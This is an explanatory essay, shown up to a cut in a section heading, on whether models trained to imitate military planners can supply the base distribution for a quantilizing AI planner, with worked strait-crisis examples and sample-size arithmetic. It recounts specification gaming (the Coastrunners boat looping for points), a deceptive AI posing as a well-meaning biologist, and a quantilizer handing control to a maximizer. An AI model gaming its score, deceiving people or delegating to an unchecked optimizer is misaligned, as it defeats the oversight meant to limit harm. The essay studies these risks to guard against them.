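# Can models trained to imitate military planners replace them as the source of plans for a cautious AI planner?

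## What is a base distribution, and why imitate military planners to get one?

Military planners turn an aim into a sequence of actions. They decide which forces move, what those forces attack and in what order, and what they leave alone. A computer can do part of this work by search. The program's designers choose a measure of success, and the program generates possible plans, estimates how each would score, and returns the one with the highest estimate. If the orders are to win quickly, the measure might subtract points for each expected day to victory and each expected friendly casualty. Such a measure is a proxy score, which covers only some of what a government and its commanders care about.

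The omissions matter because a search over all possible plans will reach plans that no staff would have considered. Suppose the quickest way to end a campaign is to disable the enemy's command network, but that network also carries the enemy's warnings of nuclear attack. A human officer would probably see the danger or would already have learned a rule against such targets. A program that ranks plans by speed will put this one first unless somebody wrote the danger into the score. An unforeseen cost is harm that a plan does but the proxy score does not count.

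Machine learning has many small, harmless cases. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists a program that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners and got its best score by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over.

Designers can try to write a better score, or they can accept that the score will have gaps and try to limit the damage. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) treats these as separate technical obstacles. Jessica Taylor proposes limiting the damage by having the program use the score to choose only among actions that people might well have taken anyway.

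### The quantilizer and its cost bound

A quantilizer is an agent that draws plans from a base distribution, ranks them by a score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution, D, gives every plan a probability, for instance the probability that a competent staff would propose it in the given situation.

The AI planner ranks the plans from highest to lowest proxy score, then goes down the ranking, adding up the probabilities that D gives them until the sum reaches q. If a plan's full probability would take the sum past q, the planner counts only the part needed to reach q. It discards the rest, divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they sum to 1, and draws one plan from the resulting distribution.

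Under the new distribution Q, a plan a that lies wholly above the line has Q(a) = D(a)/q, a plan on the line has less, and a plan below it has zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan. This means the density ratio Q(a)/D(a), which is how many times as probable the plan is under the quantilizer as under the base distribution, never exceeds 1/q.

Let c(a) be the unforeseen cost of plan a, which is zero or more. The quantilizer's expected unforeseen cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all plans. Because Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q, this sum is at most 1/q times the expected unforeseen cost of the base distribution. The scheme is attractive because this limit holds even if nobody knows c. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was a research fellow, announced the work in *New paper*, which gives the factor as at most 10 for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% and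 at most 100 for one that picks from the top 1%.

Carey shows that a designer who instead adds a bonus for human-like plans to the proxy score and maximizes the total gets no comparable protection. Where plans vary continuously, the maximizer picks one exact plan with certainty, although the base distribution gives that plan a probability of zero. All the unforeseen harm could come from that plan, and the loss has no limit. Among rules that keep the density ratio below 1/q, the quantilizer reaches the highest expected score because it raises the probability of the top-ranked plans as far as that ratio allows.

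### Ten plans for a closed strait

Take an invented case. A hostile state has closed a strait to shipping, and a planner must reopen it fast. There are ten candidate plans. The proxy score rewards speed, on a scale to 100. The unforeseen costs are in arbitrary points of harm, and the planner cannot see that column. With q = 0.2:

| Plan | Base probability | Proxy score | Unforeseen cost | Quantilizer's probability |
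|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the command network | 0.01 | 95 | 101 | 0.05 |
| Strike the coastal missile launchers | 0.09 | 88 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Sweep mines under air cover | 0.20 | 80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Escort convoys through | 0.10 | 74 | 1 | 0 |
| Seize an island in the channel | 0.10 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Blockade the adversary's ports | 0.10 | 63 | 1 | 0 |
| Jam the coastal radars | 0.10 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
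| Mass an allied fleet offshore | 0.10 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Reroute shipping and build up forces | 0.10 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Negotiate while patrols continue | 0.10 | 34 | 1 | 0 |

The first two plans together have 0.10 of the base probability. The minesweeping plan has 0.20, so the cutoff at 0.2 keeps only half of that. Dividing the kept probabilities by 0.2 gives the last column.

Human planners, choosing plans in the base proportions, would average a score of about 64 and an unforeseen cost of 2. The quantilizer averages a score of about 84 and a cost of 6, which is within the limit of 5 × 2 = 10. A maximizer always picks the attack on the command network, so it has a score of 95 and a cost of 101.

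Changing q moves the quantilizer between imitation and maximization. At q = 1 it discards no plans and so reproduces the planners. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring plan to which the base distribution gives any probability. In the example, it already does this at q = 0.01. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.05 raises the average score from 88.7 to 89.4 and the average cost from 11 to 21. An operator who could see only the scores would notice a small improvement. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, raises the concern that a quantilizer gives its operator a parameter that seems to improve performance as it is adjusted, up to a possibly sudden failure.

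### What the bound assumes about people

The bound is relative, so a limit of five times the harm in people's ordinary plans is low only if those plans do little harm. The safety argument therefore depends on the claim that people seldom do great unforeseen harm in their ordinary plans.

Carey's version of the assumption is that a teacher may leave things out of the explicit instructions but must then show them in the demonstrations. Formally, the average hidden loss over the demonstrated actions is at most some number k. Military planners plausibly meet this condition for much of what a proxy score would miss. They avoid certain targets because of law, doctrine, habit or fear of retaliation, and their plans reflect that restraint even where no one has stated it. The argument for taking the base distribution from professional planners is that a uniform draw from all physically possible strike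 lists would contain none of this restraint.

The assumption also explains why rare plans are the dangerous ones. *Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) assumes that a proxy score is not far wrong on average over the base distribution. This tightly limits the error on common plans but hardly limits it on rare ones. If the average overestimate is at most 2 points, a plan with probability 0.01 could be 200 points worse than its score, and a one-in-a-million plan could be two million points worse. The quantilizer relies only on this average limit and is designed for the worst case of where the errors lie.

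There are some conditions in the small print, and war strains most of them.

The derivation above needed c(a) never to be negative, so it counts only harm and gives no credit for benefits that the score missed. Suppose the negotiation plan in the table would have led to a lasting settlement worth 200 points. The base distribution's net hidden cost is then 2 − 20 = −18, a net benefit, but the quantilizer never negotiates and still does 6 points of harm. Someone who knew only that human plans turn out well on balance would therefore know nothing about how the quantilizer's plans turn out. Carey proves that a weaker guarantee survives if hidden benefits have a ceiling b. The hidden loss can then reach k/q + b(1 − q)/q, and at q = 0.2 the second term is four times the ceiling. With no ceiling, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. For war planning, it seems best to measure gross harm and ask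 whether human planners do little of it, which is harder to believe than that their plans turn out well on balance.

Repetition is another problem. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A planner that quantilizes each move at q = 0.2 can make a move up to 5 times as probable as people would, so it can make a particular sequence of ten moves up to 5 to the tenth power, or nearly ten million, times as probable. If the harm lies in the sequence, as it does when each side answers the other's last step, the limit on each move gives no protection. Quantilizing once, over plans for the whole campaign, restores the limit of 5, but the plans are longer and there are fewer human examples of them.

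According to the same announcement, quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad expected results, which fairly describes a nuclear crisis. If one staff plan in a thousand would set off an uncontrolled escalation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose such a plan up to one time in ten. Finding out how often real planners have written such plans requires checking the historical record.

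### From "what a human would do" to a trained model

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where "trusted" distributions come from. When MIRI announced Taylor's AAAI-16 workshop paper on quantilizers, it had already tentatively suggested using a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The resulting quantilizer would behave like a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

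Forum posts had discussed related ideas for some months. The tag page *Quantilization*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists a first post by Taylor on 28 September 2015, about maximizing a score under a conservative limit on cost, and *Another view of quantilizers* on 9 January 2016. Paul Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another early post, looks for a way to combine imitation of humans with a second decision procedure. According to Christiano, imitation suits reasoners powerful enough to imitate people successfully, but real systems are likely to be very strong in some respects and weaker than people in others. A model that imitates a military planner has the same problem, because it must be able to write the plan that the planner would have written.

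Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, credits Taylor's paper with the idea of training a generative model on human actions, and applies it to language models. Jermyn proposes training a model on text that people wrote, telling it that it is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and having it write out how that person would go about it. Each answer is one draw from the base distribution. The instruction is an early example of a persona prompt, which tells a language model to answer as a person with a stated role, background or temperament. The weak point, as Jermyn notes, is that a draw may come from someone who wrongly believes he is good.

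Jermyn ends up doubting the whole approach, arguing that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than the underlying model only by moving away from what that model would ordinarily produce, and becomes more dangerous to the same degree. A commenter on the post seems right that a quantilizer is a way to be safer than a system that searches without a human model, but shouldn't be expected to be safer than the human model itself. The commenter adds that the larger weakness is a training distribution that was unsafe in the first place.

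Carey ran a small-scale test of quantilizers that learned from human decisions, using three simulated tasks: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball table. The quantilizers learned by behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a model learns to predict the next recorded human decision. In every task, an optimizer trained on the proxy score gamed it and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, quantilizing improved the hopping robot's results substantially at q = 0.01 but made results somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so it did not predict where quantilizers would outperform imitation.

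None of these works is about war, and the LessWrong page describes the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a practical design. The military version replaces Taylor's unspecified human with a planning staff.

### Why real plans will not do

The textbook construction assumes a list of all plans with their probabilities. A working program would draw N plans from D, score them, and choose at random among the best m. Each draw has at most a 1/m chance of being chosen, and a given plan a appears N × D(a) times on average, so the program picks it with a probability of at most D(a) × N/m. When m/N = q, this is the same limit as before, D(a)/q.

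The number of drafts needed depends on how selective the operator wants to be. Five are enough for q = 0.2, but picking from the top 1% takes at least a hundred, and picking from the top 0.1% takes a thousand. Each new situation also requires a fresh set. Jermyn points out that the returns diminish quickly. Selection is usually measured in bits, with each bit halving the field, so a hundred drafts give fewer than seven bits and a thousand give about ten.

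Carey's hopping robot learned from 3,835 human runs, which Carey and a student volunteer recorded in around four hours. Nobody can collect campaign plans at that rate. A military headquarters commonly works up a handful of courses of action, compares them and takes one forward. These options are also not independent draws, since a staff tries to make them differ from one another. For a crisis that nobody foresaw there may be no plan on file, and most existing plans are secret.

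A model trained to imitate planners removes the shortage, because it can write a thousand drafts overnight for a situation that arose that morning. But the bound then holds relative to the model, and it holds relative to real planners only to the extent that the model gives harmful plans no more probability than they would.

### Language models and wargames

The obvious candidate for a stand-in is a language model. Developers first train it to predict text. They split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After this training, the model is called a pretrained model. The product of its probabilities for the successive tokens of a document is the probability of the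 whole document, given whatever text came before. A pretrained model is therefore already a probability distribution over written plans, conditional on a written description of the situation, and drawing a plan from it means drawing one token after another. However, it imitates the writers of its training data, who include far more novelists and newspaper columnists than staff officers.

Most language models in public use have gone through a further stage of training called preference tuning. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In some versions, an AI system supplies the ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, measured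 by KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another. Tuning makes a model far easier to instruct, but it also shifts the distribution from text that somebody might have written towards answers liked by raters, who are seldom military planners.

To test whether either kind of model chooses as planners do, researchers need to give the model and human experts the same decision. They can do this with a wargame, a structured exercise in which players make military or political decisions in a fictional conflict. The Prussian army used wargames to train its officers in the nineteenth century. The organizers of a wargame write a scenario and assign the players roles, often on opposing teams. The players choose their moves, sometimes from a fixed menu and sometimes in free text, and umpires or a set of rules determine what happens before the next move. Researchers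 can run one scenario many times, with experts in some runs and a language model in others, and compare their choices. But the players know that nobody will die, so experts may choose differently than they would in a real war, and a choice from a menu is much less than a plan.

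## How accurate must the imitation be, and how many checks would show it?

The quantilizer's cost limit holds relative to the stand-in, but we need one that holds relative to human planners. For a given situation, let H(x) be the probability that a competent staff would write plan x, let B(x) be the probability that the stand-in writes it, and let c(x) be the plan's unforeseen cost, as before.

H has to describe a population of planners, because a good enough prediction of one officer on one morning would put nearly all the probability on a single plan and leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Calculations below that cite no source come from these definitions, not from a published proof.

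### The density-ratio condition

Suppose some number k satisfies B(x) ≤ kH(x) for every plan x. The quantilizer chooses plan x with probability at most B(x)/q, and therefore at most kH(x)/q. Summing over plans as before shows that its expected unforeseen cost is at most k/q times the human planners'. Since B and H each sum to 1, k is at least 1, and it can equal 1 only when the imitation is perfect.

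In the strait example, human planners propose disabling the command network 1% of the time. Suppose a stand-in proposes it 5% of the time, proposes negotiation 6% of the time instead of 10%, and otherwise matches the planners. Then k = 5. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer picks the plan to disable the command network one time in four, and its average cost rises from 6 to 26, still under the limit of 25 × 2 = 50. Its average score also rises, from 84 to 87, so an operator who compared the planners and the stand-in by these scores would prefer the stand-in, even though it is worse.

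This must hold for every plan because nobody knows which plans are harmful. If the stand-in writes even one plan k times as often as people do, all the harm could be in that plan, and the stand-in's expected harm would then be exactly k times that of the human planners. Someone who knew which plans were harmful could check only those, but could also penalize them in the proxy score and would hardly need a quantilizer.

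Omissions raise k much less. If a stand-in never writes half of what people write (measured by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion, each remaining plan becomes twice as probable and k is only 2. The stand-in is less useful, though, because the missing half may include the plan that the situation requires. Usefulness depends on the opposite ratio, H(x)/B(x). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies selecting among several answers from a language model using a reward model that differs from the true reward. Its guarantees depend on coverage, which is roughly how much probability the language model gives to good answers. Even a stand-in that covers human plans very well can write a dreadful plan one time in a hundred.

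A small k is harder to achieve with a language model than it sounds, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If B makes each token of a 1,000-token plan just 1% more probable than human writers would, the whole text becomes about 21,000 times as probable. Usually B makes some tokens too probable and others not probable enough, so the errors partly cancel. Many texts also express the same plan, so it makes sense to compare the total probability of all texts that order the same actions. Still, small errors per token are poor evidence that k is small.

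### Plans that no human would write

Suppose the stand-in gives a share e of its probability to plans that no human planner would write, and divides the rest exactly as people do. For those plans H(x) = 0, so no k satisfies the condition, and the harmlessness of human plans gives no bound. Carey proves the corresponding result for demonstrations. If a strategy gives any probability to an action that never occurs in them, some hidden cost consistent with adequate demonstrations makes the expected loss unlimited.

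There is still a limit on how often the quantilizer chooses a non-human plan, because it multiplies each plan's probability by at most 1/q. If the stand-in produces a non-human plan with probability e, the quantilizer chooses one with probability at most e/q. For e = 0.01, that limit is 10% when q = 0.1 and 100% when q = 0.01. In the second case, the quantilizer may never choose a human plan, even though the stand-in imitates people perfectly 99% of the time.

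These are worst cases, in which every non-human plan outranks the human ones. Many would rank lower, because any sensible scorer gives a low score to a plan that breaks off in the middle or sends submarines across a desert. But other errors raise the score. If the scorer takes the number of tanker aircraft from the plan itself, a plan that relies on tankers the air force does not own will appear to finish sooner than one that uses only the tankers it has. Human planners have also spent a lot of effort looking for fast plans within the usual limits, so a plan that scores far above theirs has quite possibly broken one of those limits. It therefore seems unwise to assume that most non-human plans will land in the discarded part of the ranking.

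An old defence of quantilizers, as MIRI explains it, is that a quantilizer will not delegate to a maximizer if delegation is bizarre under its base distribution. This answers the objection that a system content with a good result might build a maximizer, since maximizers are very good at producing good results. No staff officer in 1990 would have written a plan that hands command of the air campaign to an autonomous optimizer. A language model imitating those officers might occasionally write one, because its training data may include many accounts of people handing work to AI agents, and that plan might well get the top score. The defence then works only to the extent that e is small.

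The stand-in's probability of writing a given plan cannot be exactly zero, because the last step of an ordinary language model gives every token a probability above zero. H may never be exactly zero either, since somebody might write almost anything. But if people would write a certain kind of plan once in a billion attempts and the stand-in writes it once in a hundred, k is ten million, so a bound exists but is too loose to be useful.

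How small e must be depends on C, the worst harm such plans could do. If h is the average unforeseen harm from human plans, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most (1 − e)h/q + eC/q. In the strait example h is 2. If C is 1,000, then e = 0.01 and q = 0.1 give 19.8 from the human part and 100 from the non-human part. To keep the non-human part no larger than the human part, e must be at most about h/C, whatever the value of q, which here is one in 500. If the worst plan could do a million times as much harm as the average human plan, which is easy to imagine where nuclear weapons are involved, e must be at most about one in a million.

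### Why training hides the problem

Standard training only weakly constrains e. A developer takes a collection of human plans and adjusts the stand-in to make them more probable. The loss on a plan x is −ln B(x), and its average over human plans equals the KL divergence KL(H‖B) plus a constant that depends only on H. The divergence is the sum over all plans of H(x) ln(H(x)/B(x)), measured in nats. Training cannot change the constant, so it minimizes KL(H‖B).

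The stand-in that produces non-human plans 1% of the time gives every human plan 0.99 times its probability under H, so H(x)/B(x) is 1/0.99 and KL(H‖B) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Over a 1,000-token plan, that is about 0.00001 nats per token. Non-human plans add nothing to the sum directly, because each term is weighted by H(x), which is zero for them. They raise the loss only by taking 1% of the probability away from human plans, so the loss is the same whether they are harmless gibberish or a first strike.

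Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite. KL(B‖H) weights each term by B(x), and the non-human plans contribute e times the logarithm of a number divided by zero, because H gives those plans zero probability.

The training loss combines the imitation model's error with a constant that measures how unpredictable human planners are. Nobody knows the constant's value, so when the loss stops falling, a developer cannot tell how much of the remaining loss is error, however closely they study it.

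A developer might therefore want to train on KL(B‖H) instead, but that requires knowing H(x) for plans the stand-in wrote, and H(x) is unknown. Even a low value would be weaker evidence than it looks, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while the cost bound depends on the ratio's maximum. For example, if people write a certain kind of plan one time in a million and the stand-in writes it one time in a hundred, the density ratio is 10,000, but KL(B‖H) is only about 0.08 nats. Michael Cohen and colleagues have proved a theorem about how little a KL limit around an imitation can guarantee.

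The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio without taking its logarithm, then subtracts 1. In the same example it is about 100, so it is much more sensitive to rare, greatly overproduced plans. The selection algorithm in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* rejects some of the drawn answers to limit this divergence between the selected answers and the language model. The assurance missing here is a limit on how far the language model departs from people.

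Developers can also reduce e when they run the stand-in by forbidding any token whose probability falls below some threshold. This should remove much of the garbled text, but it does little to prevent a fluent plan in which each sentence follows naturally from the last, yet no staff would have proposed the whole.

### Drawing many and keeping the best

The simplest way to select from a stand-in is best-of-N sampling, which draws N plans and keeps the one with the highest score. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the post that proposed using language models as base distributions, warns that drawing more samples raises the chance that one is non-human. Its example is a deceptive AI that poses as a capable and well-meaning biologist.

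If a share e of the stand-in's plans are non-human, the chance that N independent draws include at least one non-human plan is 1 − (1 − e)^N. For e = 0.01 and N = 100, this is 63%. If non-human plans always score highest, this is also the chance that the system chooses one.

| Share of non-human plans, e | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 100% | 63% |
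| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% |

The table gives the worst-case chance of choosing a non-human plan. Best-of-100 makes any plan at most 100 times as probable as the stand-in does, the same limit as for q = 0.01. It does better than the quantilizer in the first row only because 37% of its batches contain no non-human plan. A working quantilizer also draws a finite batch, so it has the same advantage to a lesser degree. One that draws 1,000 plans and picks at random among the best 10 chooses a non-human plan about 88% of the time in the worst case.

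When e is small, the two methods are nearly equally risky at the same strength. Reducing e tenfold improves safety about as much as selecting ten times less aggressively, without lowering the score, so an accurate stand-in is very valuable.

### Plans made in steps

A crisis unfolds over a series of moves, and the limit weakens with each move that the planner quantilizes separately. At q = 0.1, five such moves can make a whole sequence up to 100,000 (10^5) times as probable as it is under the base distribution.

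An ordinary-looking case reaches this maximum. Suppose that at each of five decisions, one staff in ten would choose the toughest option, whatever had happened before, and that the toughest option always gets the highest proxy score. Human staffs would choose it all five times in only one crisis in 100,000. The quantilizer would do so in every crisis, even though one human staff in ten would make each individual choice.

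The stand-in's errors compound too. If its density ratio is at most k at every move, the limit for a five-move sequence is (k/q)^5. If 1% of its moves are non-human, the worst-case rate at q = 0.1 is 10% per move, which gives a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of at least one such move in five. Any later move responds to a situation that no human staff would have got into, so there are no human decisions to compare it with.

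An operator could set a limit of 10 over the whole sequence and divide it among the five moves. Each move would then need q = 0.63, a very mild selection that discards roughly the worst third of the options and chooses at random from the rest.

Quantilizing once over the whole campaign avoids the compounding, but strictly it means quantilizing over policies, which are complete rules for what to do in every situation that may arise. Carey treats each policy as a single action, so the base distribution must give probabilities to entire policies. A campaign plan with branches for the enemy's likely reactions only approximates a policy, because no staff writes down a response to every possible situation.

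Carey also notes that real quantilizers, unlike those in the theory, have only samples from the base distribution and only approximate its top fraction. The pinball experiment used 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was only about four games.

Theorists have proved some results that use more of the structure of a multi-step problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that moves between states of the world and receives a reward in each. In some states, called corrupt, the observed reward differs from the true one. The quantilizing agent moves at random until it has visited every state. Then, from the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold, it picks one at random, goes there and stays.

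If a fraction f of the states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √f, on a scale where the highest reward is 1. The agent's long-run shortfall in true reward is then at most 1 − (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the shortfall is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that pursues the highest observed reward can have a shortfall close to 1.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent must be able to reach any state and stay there, states with high observed rewards must be plentiful, and the number of corrupt states must be limited. The first assumption does not hold in war, because a general cannot visit every outcome before choosing one. The agent also picks uniformly among states rather than from a human distribution, so the theorem supports random choice near the top of a ranking but does not show that imitating people makes the agent safe.

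Everitt and colleagues give a small example in which one action leads to a good state with an observed reward just below 1, and many other actions all lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of zero. Agents that choose actions with some randomness nearly always end up in the corrupt state, since most actions lead there. The quantilizing agent randomizes over states instead, and goes to each one half the time. Similarly, if a military planner adds randomness to its individual orders, most of those orders may lead to the same war.

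Another result bounds a policy's expected harm by comparing the time it spends in each situation with the time human commanders would spend there. Suppose that unforeseen harm depends on the situation and adds up over the time spent in it. If a policy spends at most t times as much time in every situation as the commanders would, its expected harm is at most t times theirs. Finding the highest-scoring policy within that limit is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently once someone has listed the situations and the probabilities of moving between them.

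This allows new sequences of moves as long as they pass through situations that people also reach fairly often. But in the case of the five tough moves, the harm comes from the sequence. The method protects against that only if "the fourth tough move in a row" counts as a separate situation, and adding the history to each situation makes the list of situations enormous.

### Counting the checks

We cannot determine e from the training loss, so reviewers have to read the stand-in's plans. Suppose they read n of its plans for one situation and find none that a human planner would not write. If e is the true share of such plans, the chance of finding none is (1 − e)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on e of very nearly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

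To keep the quantilizer's worst-case risk e/q below 1%, e must be below 0.01q. Showing this requires reviewing about 3,000 plans without finding a failure at q = 0.1, and about 30,000 at q = 0.01. At twenty minutes per review, that is 1,000 hours of expert time for q = 0.1 and 10,000 hours, or about five working years, for q = 0.01. If the reviewers find one failure among n plans, the upper limit on e rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so at q = 0.1 they would need to review roughly 4,700 plans instead of 3,000.

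All of this applies to a single situation, because B and H are both conditional on the description of the crisis. A stand-in that writes sensible plans for a blockade may write wild ones after a nuclear test. Reviewers could spread their 3,000 readings over 3,000 different scenarios, but that would put a limit only on the average e across scenarios. An average of one in a thousand could mean that the stand-in writes only non-human plans in one scenario out of a thousand, and the crisis that matters is likely to be unusual.

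Reviewers can do fewer checks by looking only at plans in the top-ranked fraction, because the quantilizer's risk is exactly the share of non-human plans there. If they check 300 plans from that fraction and none is non-human, the risk is below 1% with the same confidence. At q = 0.01, the stand-in must write 30,000 drafts to supply those 300 plans, but machine drafts cost little compared with expert hours. The saving is large enough that a random sample is not worth reviewing if the scorer and q are already settled.

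However, this result holds only for that scorer and that q. If an operator changes the proxy score, different plans rank highest and the reviews must be repeated. A clean random sample remains valid for any score because it bounds e itself.

A risk of 1% may also be far too high. If e has to be one in a million, as in the nuclear weapons calculation above, a random sample would need three million clean reviews for each situation.

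The same arithmetic applies to human data. One wargame study compared language models with 48 teams of national-security experts. If a model sometimes takes an extreme action that none of the 48 teams took, human teams might still take it occasionally, because zero out of 48 gives a 95% upper limit of about 6% on the human frequency. A model that takes the action in 5% of its runs might be imitating people accurately or doing something no expert would ever do, and 48 teams are too few to tell which. Showing that fewer than 1% of human teams would take the action requires about 300 teams, with none taking it, and lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000.

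A single human example barely narrows the estimate. If one team out of 48 takes the action, the 95% interval for the human frequency runs from about 0.05% to 11%. For a model that takes the action 1% of the time, the density ratio could be anywhere from 0.09 to 19. Estimating k for rare plans therefore depends mostly on collecting more human decisions, and running the model more often does not help.

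### Can reviewers recognize a plan that no human would write?

The sample sizes above assume that a reviewer who meets a non-human plan will notice it. Experienced officers would probably catch obvious errors, such as a unit that does not exist or a fleet that covers a week's distance overnight. They would have more trouble recognizing a coherent, well-written plan that no colleague would have produced, because they would have to estimate the frequency of something they have never seen.

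History suggests that reviewers would reject some plans a human staff might write and accept some it would not. Senior American officers thought MacArthur's plan to land at Inchon in 1950 was reckless, but it succeeded. In 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed staging attacks and blaming them on Cuba to justify invading the island. A reviewer who found that proposal in a stand-in's output might well mark it as inhuman, although a real staff wrote it. If reviewers reject too much, the stand-in becomes duller than necessary. The greater danger is that they pass a plan because its format and vocabulary resemble those of hundreds of genuine ones.

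Passing a blind comparison would be weak evidence that the stand-in is accurate enough. In such a test, experts read plans, half from people and half from the stand-in, and guess the source of each. If 1% of the stand-in's plans are non-human and the rest match the human distribution exactly, even a perfect judge is right only 50.5% of the time. That rate would be two standard errors above chance only after about 40,000 guesses. If experts can't tell the stand-in's plans from their colleagues', its typical plans are good imitations, but the quantilizer's risk comes from the atypical ones.

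Developers could train a classifier to judge whether a plan came from the stand-in or from human planners. Given equal numbers of plans from both, an ideal classifier would put the probability that plan x came from the stand-in at B(x)/(B(x) + H(x)), and developers could calculate the density ratio B(x)/H(x) from that. A plan that is ten times as probable under the stand-in would get 91%. But developers would need human plans from the same situation to train the classifier, and it will be least reliable about rare plans for the same reason that 48 teams are too few.

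Commanders might prefer simply to ask whether they would sign the plan. This check is worth doing and takes only one review per recommended plan. However, people approve many plans they would never have written, so approval doesn't limit the density ratio. An officer can refuse a plan because of harm he recognizes, but drawing on human plans was meant to limit harm that nobody recognizes, through habits and rules the planners may not be able to explain.

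Reviewers who sometimes miss a non-human plan need larger samples. If they catch a fraction d of such plans, a clean result in n reviews limits e to about 3/(nd), so reviewers who catch half of them must read 6,000 plans instead of 3,000. No number of clean reviews limits the share of a kind of plan that reviewers always mistake for human work. An organizer can estimate d by planting known non-human plans among the ones under review, but the estimate covers only the kinds of plan the organizer thought to plant.

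## How is a stand-in for a human planner built?

Different ways of building a stand-in produce different mistakes, so how much checking it needs depends partly on how it was built. The easiest method is to instruct a general language model to act as a planner. Developers can also train a model on doctrine, on recorded decisions or on human judgements about which of two plans is better, and they can try to copy a specific person.

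### Telling a general model whom to imitate

A persona prompt needs no training data. An operator only has to give the model the facts of the crisis and a description of the planner, such as a cautious chief of plans with thirty years in the navy. Changing the planner's rank, service or temperament changes the distribution of plans the model produces, so an operator can create a varied group of simulated planners in an afternoon.

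By Bayes' rule, describing the planner as aggressive makes a plan more probable to the extent that the model associates such plans with that description. Far more novelists than staff officers wrote the training data, so the model may produce a stock character who attacks every time, whereas a real officer with that reputation usually does what his colleagues would do. The method doesn't check the output against an officer's decisions, so this has to be done afterwards in wargames.

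The wording of the prompt also matters, because two descriptions that an officer would call equivalent may give different distributions, and the operator has no basis for preferring either. An operator who tries ten prompts and keeps the one whose plans look best has already done some selection before the quantilizer starts, which the cost bound does not account for.

### Training on doctrine

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialized collection of text. The developer gathers a military service's manuals and regulations and trains the model to predict them token by token. The resulting model writes in the service's vocabulary.

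TRACLM is a well-documented example from the US Army. Ruiz and Sell built three generations of it at an analysis centre of Army Futures Command and describe them in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024). They downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, containing over 80 million tokens. Regulations made up 20% of the usable text, technical manuals 15% and field manuals 7%.

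The first version learned from nearly raw text and could not reliably follow instructions. For the second, Ruiz and Sell added about 52,000 general questions and answers. For the third, they used another language model, Mixtral, to turn the Army publications into about 500,000 questions and answers and to grade its own output. They also mixed in about 300,000 general pairs. The third version therefore learned doctrine largely as Mixtral had rephrased it.

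Ruiz and Sell then gave the models 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point and the Army's Command and General Staff College. The third version of TRACLM answered 69.9% correctly. Mixtral, which is about eight times larger, answered 70.3%, a lead of two questions, and Llama 3, a general model about the size of TRACLM, answered 72.9%. TRACLM beat a general chatbot made from the same pretrained model by nine points, but it also beat that chatbot by nine points on a test of general knowledge, so its higher score on the officers' questions may not have come from knowing doctrine. Its advantage was clearer on some other Army tests, such as judging whether one sentence correctly follows another.

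These tests measure what a model knows about doctrine, but not whether it decides as officers do. An exam question has one correct answer, while competent officers often disagree about a plan. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) starts from this disagreement in its own work on imitating decision-makers. Its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) notes that two seasoned leaders may make different tactical decisions in the same situation.

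In one of Ruiz and Sell's sample conversations, a user asks TRACLM which principle of sustainment matters most for getting fuel and ammunition to an armoured brigade as its units advance away from their support area. TRACLM gives a sensible answer, anticipation, and explains why. But an officer in that position has to decide how many fuel trucks to send, which road they should take, and whether to halt the advance until they arrive.

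The scoring method also discards the probabilities that a quantilizer needs. It takes the model's five most probable next tokens, removes any that are not valid answers, and records the most probable one left. A model that gives the right letter a probability of 51% gets the same mark as one that gives it 99%. Ruiz and Sell hope eventually to rate models against military ranks, for example as performing like an average Army captain. A model with that rating would have roughly a captain's knowledge, but it could still write plans that no captain would write.

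To learn decisions from documents, a model needs examples that pair the orders and intelligence a staff received with the plan it then wrote. Manuals describe how to develop and compare courses of action but do not record which ones staffs chose. Whether a developer could get enough examples depends on what armed forces have kept and would release. Each example would also have to fit within the amount of text the model can process at once. The third TRACLM handles 4,096 tokens at a time, or about 3,000 English words, and Ruiz and Sell found that it makes up more information as it approaches that limit.

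### Learning from recorded decisions

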